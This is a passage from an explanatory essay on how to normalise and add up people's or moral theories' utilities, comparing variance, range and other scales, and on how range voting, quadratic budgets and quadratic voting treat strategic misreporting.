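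The mathematics carries over to people if we give everyone equal weight instead of a credence. Cotton-Barratt first wrote up the main proofs as results about combining people's preferences, although the problem of moral uncertainty prompted them. But the case for using the results is different for people, because they have welfare, a planner can treat them unfairly, and they can lie about what they want.

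### Two classes or a few extremes

Suppose a town has 100 plans to choose from. Ann cares only about whether a plan spares the woods, so she gives 1 to the half that do and 0 to the rest. Ben gives 1 to a plan he thinks is wonderful, 0 to one he thinks is terrible, and scores close to 0.5 to the other 98, with small differences between them. If we equalise ranges, Ann's scores for a plan that spares the woods and one that doesn't differ by 1, while Ben's scores for two ordinary plans barely differ, so Ann nearly always gets her way.

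Ann's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.07. Equalising them makes Ben's small differences count about seven times as much relative to Ann's as they did before.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the same point with the example of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Saving a few people matters very little by comparison, so she must tell the truth. That would be true even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

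Equalising variances shrinks the absolutist's range relative to the utilitarian's, but it may not shrink it enough. Suppose Sophie's family has four members, each life saved counts as one happy life, and absolutism condemns exactly half of all options, which is the split that gives it the least influence. Right and wrong are then two standard deviations apart, so with a 1% credence in absolutism, lying loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Saving four lives gains 0.99 × 4 divided by the utilitarian standard deviation, so Sophie should lie, as intended, only if that standard deviation is below about 198 lives. But variance squares every deviation, so options that affect ten billion lives can push the standard deviation above 198 even if they make up only one in 2.5 quadrillion of all options. With the mean absolute deviation from the median, which doesn't square anything, they could make up one in 50 million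 before Sophie had to tell the truth.

### Paying to learn what you want

Stuart Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several of these measures as the amount of utility someone would give up to get something. Maximum minus mean is the most utility someone would give up to choose for themselves instead of letting chance decide. It is also the most that someone who knew nothing about their own preferences would give up to learn them, since otherwise they could only pick at random.

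The range is what a person would pay to take over a decision from a nemesis who always picks their worst option. Mean minus minimum is what they would pay to have the option picked at random instead of by the nemesis. The mean absolute difference is what they would pay, on average, to get the better of two randomly drawn options instead of the worse. Armstrong finds no similar interpretation for variance, because it depends on squared differences.

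These prices are in each person's own utility, so they don't provide an outside unit. (If people paid in pounds, we would again be assuming that a pound is worth the same to everyone.) It is also hard to see why people's prices should be equal. Suppose Ann is equally happy with nine of ten options but dreads the tenth, while Ben loves one and is indifferent between the other nine. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random choice would give Ann 0.9 on average, so she would give up only 0.1 to learn her preferences. Ben would average 0.1, so he would give up 0.9. If we set these amounts equal, Ann's dread counts nine times as much as Ben's love. If we equalise mean minus minimum instead, Ben's love counts nine times as much as Ann's dread.

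Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both measures for this reason. They see no reason to treat unlikely disasters differently from unlikely triumphs, and Ann's utilities are a mirror image of Ben's. The other four measures give Ann and Ben the same size.

### Equal say as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues decide between the remaining measures using a principle of equal say, which requires that parties with the same weight have the same influence over decisions. They illustrate it with two versions of utilitarianism, one concerned with total well-being and the other with average well-being. If we assume that the two agree about the stakes in a world of one person, the total version wins almost every real decision, because the total changes by billions of units when the average changes by one. If we assume instead that they agree about the stakes in a world of 10^100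 people, the average version wins, so either assumption favours one theory from the start.

Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on a sum of utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a person's influence by how far their utility function is from indifference. With four options, a utility function is a list of four numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Ann's point is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the points that represent indifference all have four equal coordinates. The nearest of these to Ann is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance is

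√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.

For Ben, the nearest point has 0.3 in every place, and the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.81. In each case the distance is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. Since everyone faces the same number of options, equal distances mean equal variances.

Pythagoras's theorem gives only one kind of distance. If we instead add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest indifferent point has the person's median utility as every coordinate, and equal distances mean equal mean absolute deviations from the median. If we use only the largest difference, every coordinate of the nearest indifferent point is halfway between the utilities of the person's best and worst options, and the distance is half the range. The argument therefore supports variance, the mean absolute deviation or the range, depending on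 how we measure distance, and there are infinitely many kinds of distance between these.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, though they admit that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste. This reason is weak, because fairness between options seems to require that distances stay the same when we relabel the options, and all three kinds of distance do. Ordinary distance also stays the same when we rotate the space, but a rotation mixes Ann's utility for A with her utility for B, and it isn't clear why this extra symmetry should matter for her influence.

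### Equal say as voting power

The other argument uses the idea of voting power from voting theory, which is the chance that a person's vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. Suppose the planner has already summed many people's utilities and adds Ann's with a weight of 0.01. If her rescaled utility is 1 higher for A than for D, adding it changes the winner from D to A only if D was ahead by less than 0.01. If D's lead is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance of this is 0.5%. If the difference in her utilities were 2, the chance would be 1%.

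Ann's chance of changing the result is therefore proportional to the difference between her utilities for the two options. Her average chance over all the pairs that might be in contention is proportional to the mean absolute difference between her utilities. Giving everyone the same average chance of changing the result means equalising their mean absolute differences.

But getting her way matters more to Ann when she cares more about the result. Her expected gain is her chance multiplied by what she gains, so a preference of 1 gives 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 and a preference of 2 gives 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which is four times as much. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference in utility between the two options. The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so giving everyone the same expected gain means equalising variances.

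The proofs assume that the planner knows nothing about what the others want. The probabilities of different patterns of utilities must stay the same when the options are relabelled, vary smoothly, and cover almost every pattern. Whether an option is on the menu must also be independent of which other options are on it. A further technical condition keeps the averages finite.

| What everyone gets an equal amount of | Measure to equalise |
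|---|---|
| Ordinary distance from indifference | Variance |
| Summed absolute distance from indifference | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest single difference from indifference | Range |
| Chance of changing the result | Mean absolute difference |
| Expected gain from changing the result | Variance |

Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because each argument arrives at variance by squaring the differences. The expected-gain argument also needs a common unit for Ann's and Ben's gains. It uses the rescaled utilities, which is consistent but can't persuade anyone who doubts that those utilities are comparable. The argument based on the chance of changing a result needs no such unit, so a sceptic about comparisons has some reason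 to prefer the mean absolute difference.

Equal voting power also doesn't mean that people get their way equally often. If everyone else in Ann's town hates what she likes, she will lose every time, but the calculation still rates her voting power as equal to theirs because it doesn't take into account what her neighbours want.

### How much should each option weigh?

Adding E also raises Ann's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.75 and slightly lowers Ben's, which increases D's lead from 0.2 to about 1. Standard deviations can change even when nobody proposes anything new. Suppose D can be carried out in two ways that differ in nothing Ann or Ben cares about. If we count these as separate options, making five instead of four, Ann's standard deviation falls to 0.49 and Ben's rises to 0.46. The sum for A is now 2.26 and the sum for each version of D is 2.18, so A wins.

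Range doesn't have this problem, because repeating an option doesn't change the utilities of the best and worst options. *Moral Uncertainty* solves it for variance by using a measure over options, which gives each option a weight so that the weights add up to 1. If D has a weight of 1/4, its two versions share that weight, and the standard deviations go back to 0.5 and 0.406.

A measure also works for some utilities that have no maximum. When each extra tree added the same amount to Ann's utility, her range was infinite. But if one tree has a weight of 1/2, two trees 1/4, three trees 1/8 and so on, her standard deviation is about 1.4 trees, and each tree is worth about 0.7 after rescaling. This works only if the weights fall quickly enough. If the weight of n trees is proportional to 1/n³, for example, the variance is infinite.

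Using spread instead of range doesn't by itself fix the case where Ann cares mostly about whether the number of stars is odd or even. If odd and even are equally likely, and Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of getting the concert ticket, the ticket is worth 0.02 standard deviations to Ann and 2 to Ben. A measure over options, meaning things that someone could bring about, leaves the stars out, because their number adds the same amount to the utility of every option.

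### One decision or all of them?

A narrow normalisation makes utility functions equal in size within each decision, using only the options on the menu. A broad one uses all the decisions that might come up and equalises the functions' average variance across them, weighted by how likely each menu is.

With only two options on the menu, every narrow method turns into a majority vote, and majority votes can go round in circles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, but the example works equally well with ten people:

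| Number of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the menu is A and B, B wins by 7 to 3. If it is B and C, C wins by 7 to 3. If it is C and A, A wins by 6 to 4, which completes a cycle. A planner who normalises over all three options every time avoids this. Everybody's utilities are equally spread out, and they sum to 9 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C.

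Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds a worse problem. Suppose someone finds two moral theories equally likely and is about to read an article that will raise their confidence in one of them to 60%. They must then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the article favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. With two options, narrow normalisation follows the likelier theory, so they will take the risk. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the article will favour it. By either theory's standards, the plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, less than the 4 they would get by always choosing the safe option.

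The same thing can happen to a group even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on three projects, each of which gives two of them 1 unit and leaves the third 3 units worse off, with a different person losing each time. Narrow normalisation treats all these stakes as equal, so every project passes by two to one. Each person ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on their own scale, so we can tell that all three would have been better off with no projects without comparing utilities between them.

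A broad method can account for a decision mattering more to one party than to another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason, but they admit that it is hard to use, because we would need to know where an option stands among all the options that anyone might face. In *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year, MacAskill and Ord join Krister Bykvist in tentatively preferring the narrow version because people can apply it. They argue that if two theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so a narrow method leaves nothing out. They also set aside the danger that adding or removing options encourages tactical voting, since theories can't lie. These defences work less well for people, who can lie and often seem to have more at stake in some decisions than in others.

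### Whose probabilities?

A broad method needs a measure over options that nobody has faced yet. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. If the measure used current probabilities instead, the exchange rate between theories would change as the person learned things. They might then choose an option knowing that choosing it would make them wish they had picked another.

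Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on probabilities from before they knew anything. He also agrees with Pivato that the measure is an ad hoc addition, which the theory needs but doesn't justify.

A group must also decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who combines preferences already has this problem. When people disagree about probabilities, no group ranking can obey the axioms of expected utility and also respect every unanimous preference, so the planner needs a single set of probabilities. There are principled ways of finding one. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that if a group is to maximise expected utility and also update its beliefs correctly, it has to add up its members' values but combine their beliefs by multiplication. If Ann thinks the chance of rain is 90%, Ben thinks it is 50%,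 and their beliefs count equally, we take √(0.9 × 0.5) for rain and √(0.1 × 0.5) for no rain, then rescale these to add up to 1, which gives a 75% chance of rain.

This answers only part of the objection. Ann and Ben can check their forecasts against the weather, but no observation shows how much weight an option should get in a measure of how much Ben cares. In their choice between A and D, D wins if each of the four options has a weight of 25%. If D's weight rises above about 35% and the others share the rest equally, A wins, because an option that Ben loves raises his standard deviation as it becomes more common. Ben would therefore want the planner to think that options like D are rare, and Ann would want the opposite, so they could argue about the weights even if both reported their utilities truthfully.

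### Influence and welfare

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims of normalisation but don't choose between them. The first is to compare how strong people's preferences really are. The second is to set those real strengths aside for the sake of fairness, so that a person with enormously strong preferences can't dictate to everyone else. The third is to help people reach an agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on the first aim.

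*Moral Uncertainty* argues that it has none. One of its examples compares a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that also counts animals. The example also works for two people. Suppose Ann cares only about humans, while Ben cares about humans just as much but also cares about animals.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Ann / SD | Ben / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
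| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

After we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation (SD), Ben seems to care less than a quarter as much about the humans as Ann does. This is false by the terms of the example if we read it as a claim about how much he cares, but it may be acceptable as a rule about power, since Ben has used up most of his influence on the animals.

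*Moral Uncertainty* also describes a man who stops finding value in art, then in other people, and finally in his own happiness. He seems to care less and less overall, but equal variance gives his remaining concerns more weight to make up for those he has lost. If Ann became depressed and lost interest in everything except what she had for lunch, her lunch would count as much as her work, friends and family used to count together. If she then lost interest in lunch too, her influence would drop from full to nothing at once.

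Equal influence also doesn't guarantee that everybody benefits. If Ann and Ben will get A unless they agree on something else, equalizing variance leads them to choose D, which takes Ann from her best option to her worst. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) requires, among other things, that a bargain between parties with different values leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement, and choosing D violates this condition. That may not matter to a planner who can impose a decision, but it will matter to people who are free to walk away.

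### People who want others harmed

If everyone gets an equal say, so do people who want to hurt somebody. Thomas Cederborg has raised this objection to having an AI act on the sum of people's preferences. It also applies to any planner who adds up normalised utilities regardless of what the preferences are about.

A single sadist can outweigh his victim whether utilities are scaled by spread or by range. Suppose Dan cares only about whether Cara suffers, and gains 1 unit if she does. Cara loses 1 unit if she suffers, and she also prefers a good day to a bad one by 0.2. Let 1% of the options by weight involve her suffering, and let good and bad days be equally common whether she suffers or not. Dan's standard deviation is about 0.10, and Cara's is about 0.14 because she also cares about what kind of day she has. Dividing by these gives a gain of 10.1 for Dan and a loss of 7.1 for Cara if she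 suffers, so the planner should make her suffer. Equal ranges lead to the same choice, with a gain of 1 for Dan and a loss of 0.83 for Cara, again because Dan cares about nothing else and Cara does.

A planner could refuse to count such preferences. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians should disregard preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice. This protects Cara, but the planner now has to judge what people's preferences are about, and statistics such as variance were attractive partly because they made that unnecessary. The planner must also decide whether to remove Dan's wish to hurt her before or after normalising. Suppose his only other preference is a very slight one for jazz over folk music. If the planner removes the wish first, normalising stretches this slight preference across his whole scale, and it counts as much as everything Cara wants. If the planner normalises first,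 Dan has almost no influence on the planner's choice.

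## Which fixed scale rewards an honest report?

So far the planner has mostly known what Ann and Ben want. A planner who has to ask them gives them a chance to misreport, and they can do so in at least four ways:

- They can multiply all their numbers, as Ben did with his factor of ten.
- They can claim to be worse off by subtracting something from every number. This doesn't affect a sum, but it can win them priority under maximin.
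- They can push a middling option to the top or bottom of their scale.
- They can invent an option that somebody else dreads, as Ben might have done with E, so that the other person's scale stretches to cover it.

Multiplying everything or pleading misery achieves nothing if the planner scales utilities from 0 to 1 or equalises standard deviations. (Some descriptions of equal variance say to divide each person's utilities by their variance. This would be a mistake. If Ben made his numbers ten times smaller, his variance would fall by a factor of a hundred, and dividing by it would leave him with ten times his original influence. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change exactly.)

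Inventing an option works on any scale that depends on the list of options. The planner can prevent this by fixing the list, or the measure over the options, before anyone can add to it. Otherwise Ann can respond by lying too. If she claims that E is no worse than D, she can again report 1 for A and 0 for D on the 0 to 1 scale, and A wins again. The lie carries no risk for her as long as E has no chance of being chosen.

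| Misreport | 0 to 1 | Lowest score 0, fixed total | Equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every number | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claim to be worse off | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Push middling options to an extreme | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay if all close races are equally likely |
| Invent an option others dread | Pays unless the list is fixed | Pays unless the list is fixed | Pays unless the measure is fixed |

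What separates the scales is how they treat middling options.

### How range voting becomes approval voting

In range voting, voters score every candidate from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. This is relative utilitarianism with the voters supplying the utilities. Suppose Cara's true utilities are 1 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0 for Z. She should give X a 1 and Z a 0, because any other scores for them would reduce her influence on the result. She still has to choose a score for Y.

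In a large election, her ballot matters only if two candidates are nearly tied, and the chance that a higher score for Y tips the result is roughly proportional to the increase. If she makes Y beat Z, she gains 0.7. If she makes Y beat X, she loses 0.3. Her expected gain from each small increase in Y's score is therefore proportional to

0.7 × (chance that Y and Z are nearly tied) − 0.3 × (chance that X and Y are nearly tied).

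This expression doesn't depend on her current score for Y, so she should raise the score to 1 if the expression is positive and lower it to 0 if it is negative. When the two ties are equally likely, she should give Y a 1. She should give Y a 0 only if a tie with X is more than 7/3 times as likely as a tie with Z. The honest score of 0.7 is optimal only if the expression is zero, and then every other score is just as good.

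If everybody reasons like this, range voting turns into approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each candidate. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove more generally that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, apart from a change of scale. A strategic voter in such an election therefore gains nothing from being able to give each candidate a score out of a hundred rather than just approve or reject them.

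The result doesn't hold for small electorates. Suppose Cara knows that the other voters' totals for X, Y and Z are either 2, 2.2 and 1 or 1, 2.2 and 2.5. If she gives Y a 0, she gets X in the first case but Z in the second. If she gives Y a 1, she gets Y in both. Any score between 0.3 and 0.8, including the honest 0.7, gets her X in the first case and Y in the second, which is the best she can do. *Overstating*, a related study of large and small electorates, also finds that voters in small ones need not exaggerate, but that giving them more grades hardly changes who can win.

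Exaggeration does the most damage when only some people do it. Suppose six voters give X a 1, Y a 0.6 and Z a 0, while four give Y a 1, X a 0.6 and Z a 0. If all ten are honest, X beats Y by 8.4 to 7.6. If the four lower their score for X to 0, Y wins by 7.6 to 6. If the six also exaggerate, by lowering their score for Y to 0, X wins again, by 6 to 4. The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) reports this problem from experience of polarised committees, where some members scored candidates truthfully and others strategically, and the system favoured some ways of voting over others.

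One remedy is to add a small chance of a random check that punishes lies. Núñez and Pivato show in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* that this can be enough to make honesty optimal in a large electorate. Another remedy is to change the limit on what people can report.

### Three budgets for one voter

Suppose Ann cares 3 about one issue and 4 about another. She reports a number for each, and her influence on each issue is proportional to the number she reports. If she reports x and y, the value of her influence is

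3x + 4y.

An honest report of (3, 4) is worth 9 + 16 = 25 to her. Whether she can do better depends on which reports the planner allows.

| Limit on the report | Best report | Value to Ann | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither number above 5 | (5, 5) | 35 | 25 |
| Numbers total at most 7 | (0, 7) | 28 | 25 |
| Squares total at most 25 | (3, 4) | 25 | 25 |

With a cap on each number, a high report on one issue doesn't limit what she can report on the other, so she reports the maximum on both. With a fixed total, each point she moves from the first issue to the second loses 3 and gains 4, so she moves them all. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, say that ordinary point-voting schemes almost always motivate voters to put all their points on one issue for this kind of reason.

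To see why honesty is optimal when the squares are limited, multiply out both sides of

(3² + 4²)(x² + y²) − (3x + 4y)² = (4x − 3y)².

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Since 3² + 4² = 25 and x² + y² is at most 25, (3x + 4y)² is at most 25 × 25, and 3x + 4y is at most 25. Ann reaches 25 only if she uses the whole budget and 4x = 3y, so she must report (3, 4). This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any number of issues. If we multiply each true intensity by the corresponding reported number and add up the results, the total is at most the length of the vector of intensities times the length of the vector of reports. The two are equal only when the reports are proportional to the intensities.

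If we plot every report Ann could make, including negative ones, the cap gives a square, the fixed total gives a diamond and the limit on squares gives a circle. Ann wants to go as far as possible in the direction (3, 4). On the square or the diamond, the furthest point is a corner, and people with quite different preferences end up at the same corner. On the circle, the furthest point in any direction lies in exactly that direction.

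Other curves reward a distorted report. If the cubes can total at most 91, the total for Ann's honest report of (3, 4), her best report is about (3.30, 3.81). She understates how much more she cares about the second issue because large numbers use up too much of the allowed total.

Even on the circle, Ann's report reveals only the ratio between her concerns. If Ben cares 30 about the first issue and 40 about the second, he also reports (3, 4). The budget rewards him for describing his priorities correctly, but he has no way to show that he cares ten times as much as Ann, if such a comparison is meaningful.

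### Fixed variance as fixed length

The same argument applies to a choice between several options. If we subtract the mean from each person's utility function, the length of the resulting vector is its distance from indifference, and equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. Fixing the variance therefore fixes the length, so everyone has to choose a report from the same sphere.

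Suppose all pairs of candidates are equally likely to be nearly tied, and Cara's chance of tipping a race between two of them is proportional to the difference between their scores. Her total expected gain over all pairs is then proportional to the sum, over all candidates, of her centred utility times her centred score. By Cauchy–Schwarz, she does best if her scores are proportional to her utilities.

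| Report for X, Y, Z | After centring and dividing by the SD | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 (honest) | 1.03, 0.32, −1.35 | 1.26 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 | 1.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.92 |

Exaggerating her support for Y raises the standard deviation of her reported utilities from 0.42 to 0.47, and dividing by this larger number shrinks her preference for X over both rivals. On the 0 to 1 scale, she could have exaggerated her support for Y without reducing X's lead over Z.

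The fairness arguments for variance assumed that the planner knows nothing about what other people want. For honesty to be optimal, the voters must also be this ignorant, or at least have no idea which races will be close. But voters read polls, which give them some idea of which races will be close.

### When influence is uneven

Suppose Ann's reports have twice as much influence on the first issue as on the second, perhaps because opinion on the first is evenly divided. The value of reporting x and y is now

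2 × 3x + 4y = 6x + 4y.

If the squares of her reported utilities can sum to at most 25, her best report is about (4.16, 2.77), the point on the circle in the direction (6, 4). It is worth 36.1 to her, compared with 34 for the honest (3, 4). It makes her appear to care more about the first issue, although she cares more about the second. If the second issue were certain to pass without her help, she would report (5, 0). A popular measure could even fail because its supporters all counted on each other to pass it.

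The planner could correct for this by doubling the weight on the square of the first report. If Ann has to keep 2x² + y² at most 34, her best report is (3, 4) again, because the extra weight exactly offsets her greater influence on the first issue. But the planner has to know how much influence she thinks she has on each issue. If Ben believes that the second issue is the close one, the weights that make an honest report best for Ann will lead him to misreport his utilities.

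This is why people who call equal variance strategy-proof add the condition that all voters share beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. Those probabilities also weight the options when we compute the variance. Honesty is optimal only if the chance that two options are nearly tied is proportional to the product of their weights. Even then, "strategy-proof" is too strong, because it should mean that a voter never gains by lying, whatever the other voters report. Here, honesty is best only on average, for a voter whose beliefs match the planner's weights.

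The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned that the assumption of shared beliefs is far from true in real elections. He also thinks quadratic voting, which limits the sum of each voter's squared votes, encourages especially bad strategic voting compared with other ways of normalising.

For example, suppose Cara believes that only Y and Z can win. With equal variances and equal weights, she should make the gap between their scores as wide as she can. Her best scores are 0 for X, 1.22 for Y and −1.22 for Z, which widen that gap from 1.67 to 2.45. They also put X, her favourite, below Y. If all the voters shared her preferences and her belief, Y would win even though they all prefer X. In range voting, Cara could give both X and Y the top score, so she would never have to score Y above X to help Y beat Z.

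Quinn adds that good results for voters matter more than strategy-proofness, and that a method encouraging mild exaggeration may do better than one that rewards honesty in theory but goes badly wrong when its assumptions fail. When voters exaggerate fully, range voting becomes approval voting, which has many defenders.

### Influence points for public goods

Tideman and Plassmann describe how Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser used a budget of squares in 1979 to design a procedure for deciding how much of each public good to provide. Suppose a town has to choose the size of its park and the number of its buses, and each resident already knows their share of the cost.

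1. The government proposes quantities, say 20 hectares of park and 50 buses.
2. Each resident receives the same number of influence points, say 25, and divides them between the two goods, using them to ask for either more or less of each.
3. The change a resident obtains is the square root of the points spent, so 9 points move the park by 3 hectares and 16 points move the fleet by 4 buses.
4. The government adds up everyone's changes, announces the new quantities and asks again.
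5. The process stops when the requested changes cancel out.

If an extra hectare is worth 3 to Ann and an extra bus is worth 4, she asks for 3 more hectares and 4 more buses. Ben asks for 4 fewer hectares and 3 more buses, and Cara puts everything into asking for 5 fewer buses. Their requests add up to 1 fewer hectare and 2 more buses, so the next proposal is 19 hectares and 52 buses. People's answers will change as the quantities do, because someone who wanted more buses may be satisfied once there are enough.

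The square-root rule keeps requests within the same circle as before. Asking for a change of x takes x² points, so the squares of a person's requests can total at most 25. The third hectare takes 5 points and the fourth takes 7. Ann stops adjusting her requests when the last point she uses on the park does her as much good as the last one she uses on buses, which happens when her requests for the two goods are proportional to their marginal value to her.

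When people's requests sum to zero, no small change in the quantities can benefit everybody. Each person's requests are a positive multiple of their marginal utilities. If a small change raised everyone's utility, multiplying the change in each quantity by a person's request for it and adding up the results would give a positive number for every person. But these numbers must total zero across people, because the requests sum to zero.

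The multiple differs from person to person, however. The procedure compares utilities by scaling everyone's marginal utilities to the same length, whether they care passionately about the town's services or hardly at all. Under Paul Samuelson's condition for the efficient supply of a public good, the amounts people would pay for one more unit should add up to its cost. Tideman and Plassmann explain that Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure satisfies a version of this condition measured in points. This version matches the one in money only if a point is worth the same number of pounds to everybody, which the government would struggle to arrange.

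They still find equal points attractive when all the goods are public, because the result then doesn't depend on who is rich. If people also care about private goods, there may be deals that benefit everyone, such as Ann paying Ben to spend his points on buses. Letting people trade points for money would allow such deals, but wealth would then affect what the town provides.

### Honest for one round

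Ann's best reply in any one round is honest, but she may do better by thinking ahead. Suppose Ben opposes the park and she expects him to spend most of his points on shrinking it. If she first pushes the number of buses far from what he wants, he will have to spend points moving it back and will have fewer left to use against the park.

*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) studies a later relative of this process, in which voters take turns adjusting a proposal and the permitted adjustments get smaller each time. Honesty is optimal for a voter who acts as if nobody will move after them, provided the planner doesn't have to adjust their answer to make it feasible. Honesty isn't optimal in general, but a single voter in a large population has little effect and would struggle to predict what later voters will do. Members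 of a group could also agree to exchange help on one issue for help on another.

Garg and colleagues compare limits on the largest change, on the sum of the changes and on the sum of their squares. A short-sighted voter has no reason to lie under any of these limits. This is compatible with the result about the three budgets because the planner asks a different question. If the planner asks Ann for her favourite point within reach and allows changes of up to 5 on each issue, (5, 5) is a truthful answer, but it doesn't reveal which issue she cares about more.

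That drawback may be worth accepting. When Garg and colleagues had more than 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers adjust the US federal budget, the limit on the largest change led consistently to one stable result, while the other two limits led to several different ones. There is also little general theory to guarantee that the version with squares converges. Hylland and Zeckhauser conjectured that their procedure would, but Garg and colleagues report that researchers had proved this only for special cases.

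### Quadratic voting

When a group uses quadratic voting to choose between two alternatives, each member can buy any number of votes for either side, paying v² pounds for v votes. The side with more votes wins. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, credit Hylland and Zeckhauser with the first version of the argument for a quadratic price.

Suppose Ann would pay £600 for her side to win, and each extra vote has a 1% chance of changing the result. Each vote is then worth £6 to her, so buying v of them gives her an expected benefit of

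6v − v²,

which is largest when v = 3. Ben would pay £800 for the other side, and his best choice is 4 votes. Ann pays £9 and Ben pays £16. As long as everyone puts the chance at 1%, people buy one vote for every £200 that winning is worth to them, so the side with more votes is the side whose supporters would pay more in total.

Only a quadratic price has this effect. People keep buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth to them, so the cost of the next vote has to rise in proportion to the number already bought. If v votes cost v³ pounds, Ann would buy 1.41 and Ben 1.63, and his stronger preference would count for too little.

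The organiser can return the money by giving each person an equal share of what the others paid. This doesn't affect anyone's decision, because no one's vote changes their own refund.

The assumption that everyone has the same chance of changing the result isn't quite true. Lalley and Weyl note that earlier arguments relied on it, and they analyse what happens without it. In their model, each person independently draws a value from a known distribution and sees only their own value. Very close votes produce an outcome somewhere between the two alternatives. They prove that as the number of voters grows, the expected loss from choosing the wrong alternative shrinks towards zero in every equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes.

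If voters' values average zero, so that neither side is the favourite, everyone buys votes almost exactly in proportion to their own value. The number of votes a typical person buys falls slowly as the electorate grows. With ten thousand times as many voters, a typical person buys a tenth as many votes.

If one side is the favourite, there can be an equilibrium in which most people buy a tiny number of votes and the favourite's lead stays about the same size however many voters there are. If the lead were small, many opponents would each be willing to buy enough votes to overturn the result on their own. If it were very large, nobody would try, the vote would almost never be close, and supporters would stop paying for votes. The lead therefore settles at a size that only someone on the losing side with one of the most extreme possible values, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist, would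 buy enough votes to overturn. The chance that the electorate contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so in a large population the favourite nearly always wins.

Voters also have to agree about how close the race is. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) considers people who are unsure what the rest of the population wants. Supporters of the underdog treat their own opinion as a sign that the underdog is more popular than it seems, so they expect a closer race and buy more votes for each pound at stake. This puts the favourite at an unfair disadvantage. In Weyl's examples, the resulting loss never exceeds 5%, where 100% means making every decision wrongly.

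Quadratic voting can have a different problem when everyone wants the same thing but some voters know more about which proposal is good. The rising price of votes can push the better-informed voters towards abstaining, and quadratic voting can then do worse than a linear rule. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites this result from Benhaim and colleagues.

For a planner who wants to compare utilities, the main objection to quadratic voting is that it adds up pounds. If £600 means more to Ann than £800 does to Ben, the rule still sides with Ben. Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend on several issues. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) gives the example of someone who casts 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third, which uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 tokens if the first vote takes one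 token. *The relationship between the normalized gradient addition mechanism and quadratic voting* analyses this version alongside a procedure that, like Hylland and Zeckhauser's, gives people a quadratic budget. With tokens, Ann's wealth no longer matters, but neither does how much she cares overall. If only one issue interests her, she will spend all her tokens on it, even if it interests her only slightly.

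### Buying votes together

Quadratic voting is weak against people who act as a group. Suppose Ann's neighbour would also pay £600 for Ann's side to win. On their own, they would buy 3 votes each. But every vote Ann buys also benefits her neighbour, so if they care about their joint gain, a vote is worth £12 to them and they should buy 6 each. Each now pays £36 instead of £9, but each person's expected net gain rises from £27 to £36. Three such people would buy 9 votes each. As Weyl shows, a group of M people who work together buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

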